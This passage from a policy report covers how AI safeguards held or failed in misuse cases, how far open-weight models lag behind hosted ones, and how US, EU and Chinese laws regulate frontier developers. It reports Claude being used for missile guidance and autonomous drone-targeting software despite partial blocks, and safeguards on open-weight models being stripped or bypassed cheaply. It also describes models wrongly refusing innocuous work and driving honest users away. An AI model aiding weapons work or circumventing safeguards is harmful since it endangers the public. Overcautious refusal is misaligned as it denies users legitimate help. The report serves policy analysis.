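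Anthropic describes the people involved in these cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, went further and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases are good evidence that researchers in those countries can get access to Anthropic's models despite regional blocks, but much weaker evidence that any of them was making a weapon.

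The purpose was clearer in most of the six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used several copies of Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In Russia, a team of freelancers developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could select people as targets and detonate without human approval. The team had loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

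Anthropic banned both groups, but the Yemenis had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the ban did not stop the finished system, which ran on local models. Anthropic has since added filters for weapons development and powerful explosives. Some of these failures therefore happened before there was a filter for the subject, and they are weak evidence of how well the new filters will work.

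Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. Anthropic points out that people who state a harmful aim are often less sophisticated, so refusals may be most reliable against novices.

None of this evidence shows how often the safeguards hold. Anthropic's report would look much the same whether its 11 biology and weapons cases were nearly all the cases that occurred or only 1% of them.

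### Easy answers and wrongly refused work

Outside studies are a useful check on companies' claims about their safeguards. In the Scale AI study of novices answering biology questions, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This is a poor result for the models of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about stricter protections, because only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one model in the study with ASL-3 safeguards. Participants could also choose among several models, so a refusal by one may not have delayed them for long.

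The percentage measures how easy people found it to get answers, not how dangerous the answers were. Developers deliberately give users much dual-use information because students and doctors need it. A filter strict enough to bring the percentage close to zero would probably block much ordinary biology.

Wrong refusals already waste honest users' time. Rescorla notes that models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives people a reason to try again. Persistence is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, which makes monitoring harder. The consequences were more serious at Hugging Face, where filters led the investigators of a real intrusion to switch to a Chinese open-weight model. In a July notice about its investigation of such models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked whether American defenders were having to choose between expensive or restricted American models and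 cheap Chinese ones. When wrong refusals lead an honest user to switch, the hosted model's developer loses a customer without preventing any harm.

Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified users, such as security teams and vaccine laboratories, a model with looser filters. They would need staff to process applications quickly, because a hospital under cyberattack can't wait a week for approval.

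### Why safeguards come off open-weight models

A downloaded model comes without filters, monitoring or bans. Its remaining safeguard is its training to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can train it away. Removing the safeguards on GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House report on Chinese models.

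Often a model has few safeguards to remove. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues later got past those controls in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, and they chose the techniques. But even strong refusals would have protected the public only from people unwilling to spend the few thousand dollars needed to remove them.

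Developers also cannot repair weak safeguards on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, so it may be the most useful measure for downloadable models, at least in biology.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding when a hosted model first reached the open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo,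 was 177 days behind.

The lag has been longer for hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That month CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a hosted model released 4 months before it. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, scoring 160 compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the two leading hosted models.

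These estimates are rough. Some of the scores on Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests, and its October figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than the lag measured from public releases.

### The House report on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them widely. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has five main findings:

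- Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy, but much of their use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. No American open-weight model competes at that price and performance.
- Much of the apparent progress behind them comes from abilities extracted from American models.
- China distributes them as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.
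- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Most of this concerns dependence on China rather than misuse by criminals. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies the chairmen examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The companies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Three companies can show why businesses adopt the models, but not how many have. The chairmen warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions, as removing Huawei's network equipment did. Software is easier to replace than equipment on thousands of masts, but it is harder to find out where it is being used.

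The report also says it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. This claim is based partly on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of a six to seven month lag is a little more reassuring, but whether defenders use the time matters more than a difference of a month or two.

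### What the lag buys

Suppose a law makes developers of hosted models keep a new hacking ability from unverified users, and doesn't bind anyone else. Attackers who can't get verified, steal the weights or defeat the safeguards then have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Defenders gain that wait, plus any access they had before the hosted model's release:

head start = defenders' early access + lag of open-weight models

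How much the head start helps depends on how fast owners repair their systems. The table shows the share of computers still vulnerable when attackers get the ability, for two invented repair speeds. In both cases, defenders have no early access and can start repairs as soon as the hosted model comes out.

| Lag | Owners repair half of the remainder every 2 months | Owners repair half of the remainder every 12 months |
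|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 35% | 84% |
| 5 months | 18% | 75% |
| 7 months | 9% | 67% |

Even a three-month lag protects about two-thirds of the computers when repair is fast, but a seven-month lag protects only a third when repair is slow. The rule would therefore achieve much more if governments also paid for repairs at schools and hospitals.

A few months is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. In November, an attacker limited to models about seven months old would have had something like Mythos Preview, while newer models could already take over a much better protected practice network. But attackers eventually get each advance, so defenders need to use the time before they do.

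The same lag is less useful in biology. If a country needs three years to build better detection and vaccine production, a head start of three to seven months covers only 8 to 19 per cent of that time. A rule on hosted models could still prevent attacks during those months, and it would give governments time to introduce simpler measures such as DNA screening.

The law might also cause open-weight models to fall further behind. If the chairmen are right that Chinese developers copy abilities from American models, keeping the strongest models from unverified users would leave those developers less to copy. The size of the effect is unclear, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

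Congress could extend the rule to open-weight models that American companies release. That would not lengthen the head start now, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo, and an American law could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi's weights in China.

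## What laws require of AI developers

Laws in California and the European Union already bind frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These laws mostly require large companies to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get official approval before it releases a model. The laws apply only to very large general-purpose models, and the American ones define dangerous hacking so narrowly that they exclude most of the attacks criminals have carried out with AI.

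### The 2023 order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so (Federal Register, 2023). Examples of such tasks included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

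The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of the state laws that followed has a separate threshold for biology.

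### How three states define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

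- give "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyber clause therefore covers AI that attacks by itself and leaves out ordinary AI-assisted hacking. A hacker who picks a victim, has a model write the attack code and approves each step is supervising the model, so the clause doesn't apply however much damage follows. It probably wouldn't have covered the espionage campaign of 2025, because people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. The attacks on shopping websites in autumn 2026 are a harder case, because the hacker gave the agents only brief instructions and left most of the work to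 them. None of the three laws defines "meaningful", so a court might have to decide whether those instructions count as supervision. The amount of damage would probably exclude that campaign anyway. Even if the court treated all the break-ins as one incident, a hypothetical loss of $5 million at each of 100 companies would total half the threshold.

The weapons clause has no such condition, so it covers a model that helps a willing person. But much of what a novice needs in a laboratory is patient help with routine problems, and a company could argue that such help is not "expert-level", as the clause requires.

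All three laws also exclude information that anyone can find in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This writes a simple version of marginal risk into law, since a developer is not responsible for facts that a search engine would also supply. The rule is easy to apply to a single fact but much harder to apply to weeks of guidance, in which every fact may be public but the selection, order and diagnosis of mistakes are not.

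California's legislators added that exclusion while narrowing the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, a developer whose weights are stolen has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. New York and Illinois have the same rule. This limit spares officials many minor reports, but a warning about stolen weights comes too late to be of much use if someone has already been hurt.

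### What companies must do

The state laws divide companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is one that trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short report with each new model, stating the intended uses and any restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates' revenue. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It must follow this framework, review it every year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

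The table compares the state laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
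| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The laws set fines only for large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish their reports and disclose incidents.

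The law requires a developer's framework to explain how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but lets the developer decide how strict they are. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. But a company that includes AI-assisted hacking in its framework might become answerable for that risk even though the law's definition excludes it.

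New York's law originally required much more of developers. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with the amended one she signed in March 2026. The first version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required yearly audits and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amendments removed the prohibition, the audits and the distillation rule, and reduced the fines.

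The distillation rule could have mattered for open-weight models, because a distilled model can acquire much of a frontier model's ability with far less computing and so may stay below the threshold. The chairmen of two House committees attribute much of the progress of Chinese open-weight models to distillation.

New York still requires more than California in some respects. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator, name their main owners and help pay to administer the law. A company that operates without registering can be fined $1,000 a day. The regulator can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, which is useful when models change every few months. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

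Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he blamed federal inaction on "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but postpones some duties for a year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must be given all the material it reasonably needs, including passages the company has removed from its public documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Because the auditor checks compliance and does not judge whether the model is safe, the audit would reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but the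 public would not learn whether the test was any good.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because so many people use them or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as having systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

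A code of practice published in July 2025 covers weapons and hacking, which the legal definition doesn't mention. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For both weapons and cyber offence, it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The AI does not have to act alone, so the code covers people who hack with AI's help, provided the attacks the AI makes possible are large and sophisticated. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

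The Act also has much larger penalties. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while California could collect at most $1 million per violation. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and, if necessary, make a developer restrict or withdraw one.

China mainly regulates the content that AI services provide to the Chinese public. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses on forbidden content, discrimination and personal data. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but gives developers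 few specific duties. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, but companies don't have to follow it. These rules do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights that a criminal abroad can download.

### Federal action in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The director does not consider chemical or biological abilities, so a model that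 was excellent at helping with a pathogen but poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Some of its provisions also resemble what opponents of developer rules and advocates of resilience want. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is not enough time to find the risks.

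The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. A restriction on sharing could prevent Britain's AI Security Institute from testing American models before release.

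The government had already acted far more forcefully than the order proposed. On 12 June the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded that it had to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the prohibition worked as a total ban because a company can hardly sort the users of such a widely distributed product by nationality overnight, and because some of the employees who maintain the models are foreign nationals.

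The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that such letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had used one so broadly before. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the use of export law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies a further legal problem, which is that the letter required a licence for the models even though users of a hosted model receive only its answers. The department had previously taken the view that potential access is not a release.

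Accounts differ on why the government imposed the ban. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people claim that Anthropic triggered it by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Others see it as an escalation of the administration's dispute with the company, which began over the Pentagon's use of its models. The ban also cut off people who were using the models for defence, including security staff in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

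The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. In a letter of 26 June, quoted by Tech Policy Press, it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 because it considered the safeguards adequate. By 1 July it had lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* contrasts the ban with the voluntary approach the president had ordered ten days earlier. Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary system now have to consider what might happen if they refuse.

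### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the largest models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of some systems before use, but it addresses discrimination. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would cover transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest, by banning superintelligent systems.

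Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators would not need a licence. Both provisions are weaker than those Amodei proposed the following month. Safety advocates also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

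Whether a federal law overrides state laws may matter more than its other details. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state rules on AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal statute could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

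### Enforcement so far

The strongest action any of these governments has taken against a developer is the June ban, which relied on export law rather than an AI statute. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until January. California has had the power to fine companies since the start of 2026, and the European Commission has a new power to do so, but neither appears to have used it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed that reading of its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so a watchdog group can publicise a violation but can't take the company to court over it.

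The public will also learn little about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it makes it hard to tell whether companies are reporting what they should.

### Why thresholds decide so much

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous models without burdening thousands of harmless ones, and the number of operations used in training is a convenient way to separate them. For a language model, a common approximation is:

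training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data

Three invented models show how far apart the results can be:

- **A molecule generator** with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- **An efficient open-weight language model** that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes 9 × 10²⁴.
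- **A large hosted model** that uses 500 billion parameters for each token, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes 1.5 × 10²⁶.

The hosted model exceeds both the European and American computing thresholds. The open-weight model falls just below the European threshold and uses less than a tenth of the computing set by the American one, although it could still be very good at hacking. The molecule generator would need about 17 million times as much computing to reach the American threshold.

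A company can estimate this number before it starts training, so it knows which rules will apply. California's SB 53 directs the state's technology department, when it recommends changes each year, to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, but a company can run them only on a model that already exists, and they may miss some of what it can do.

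Computing power becomes a worse guide to a model's danger as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. A fixed threshold would then exclude newer models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover. All three state laws reduce this problem a little by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, which Cooley warns could put a model over the threshold after its original training.

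The revenue threshold protects startups from the fixed costs that critics of regulation fear. But the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how much its developer earns, and a company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from them. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

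### Three cases

| Case | State laws | EU AI Act | Federal order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm's molecule generator | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered |
| A hosted frontier model that a user asks for help with a pathogen | Developer covered, but no duty to refuse | Developer must assess and reduce the risk | Only if the model is good enough at hacking and the developer joins |
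| An open-weight model that a criminal uses for hacking | Developer covered if the model exceeds 10²⁶; the attack is probably not a reportable incident | Developer covered if the model exceeds 10²⁵ or the Commission designates it | Same conditions as for the hosted model; prosecutors must give priority to the criminal |

The state laws would not cover the molecule generator even if their thresholds were lower. They apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the generator only proposes chemical structures. For the same reason, they would not cover a generator owned by a drug company with billions in revenue. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also require "significant generality". The lower biological threshold in the 2023 order would not have covered the generator either, because chemical structures are not biological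 sequences. In any country that has passed the laws the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, the firm's staff would still be criminally liable if they made a compound to poison people.

The state laws could cover part of this case if a frontier model, working as a coding agent, operates the generator for a novice who wants a weapon. They count the agent's part as a catastrophic risk if it materially contributes to harm on the required scale. The laws would then impose duties on the agent's developer, but still not on the generator's.

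Legislators wrote these rules for hosted models. California's SB 53 already requires the developer of such a model to have a framework for handling dangerous requests and to follow it. If the developer promises in its framework to filter dangerous biology and then switches the filter off to save money, the state can fine it. But if the developer never promised a filter, it may not violate SB 53 when its model answers such a request. The answer would also not count as a critical safety incident unless it led to harm. The EU AI Act is stricter because it requires the developer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can step in if the developer's measures are inadequate.

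Developers of open-weight models have duties mainly before release. All the state laws treat publishing weights as deployment, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish its report before releasing the weights, and a large developer must also follow its framework. European law exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. After release, the states' cyber clause does not cover an attack in which a hacker directs the model, because the hacker is supervising it. Removing a model's safeguards does not make someone a frontier developer.

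Laws are even harder to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law covers a model that operates in the state even if a company trained it elsewhere, but the attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American office or assets. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Controls on the chips needed for training apply before publication.
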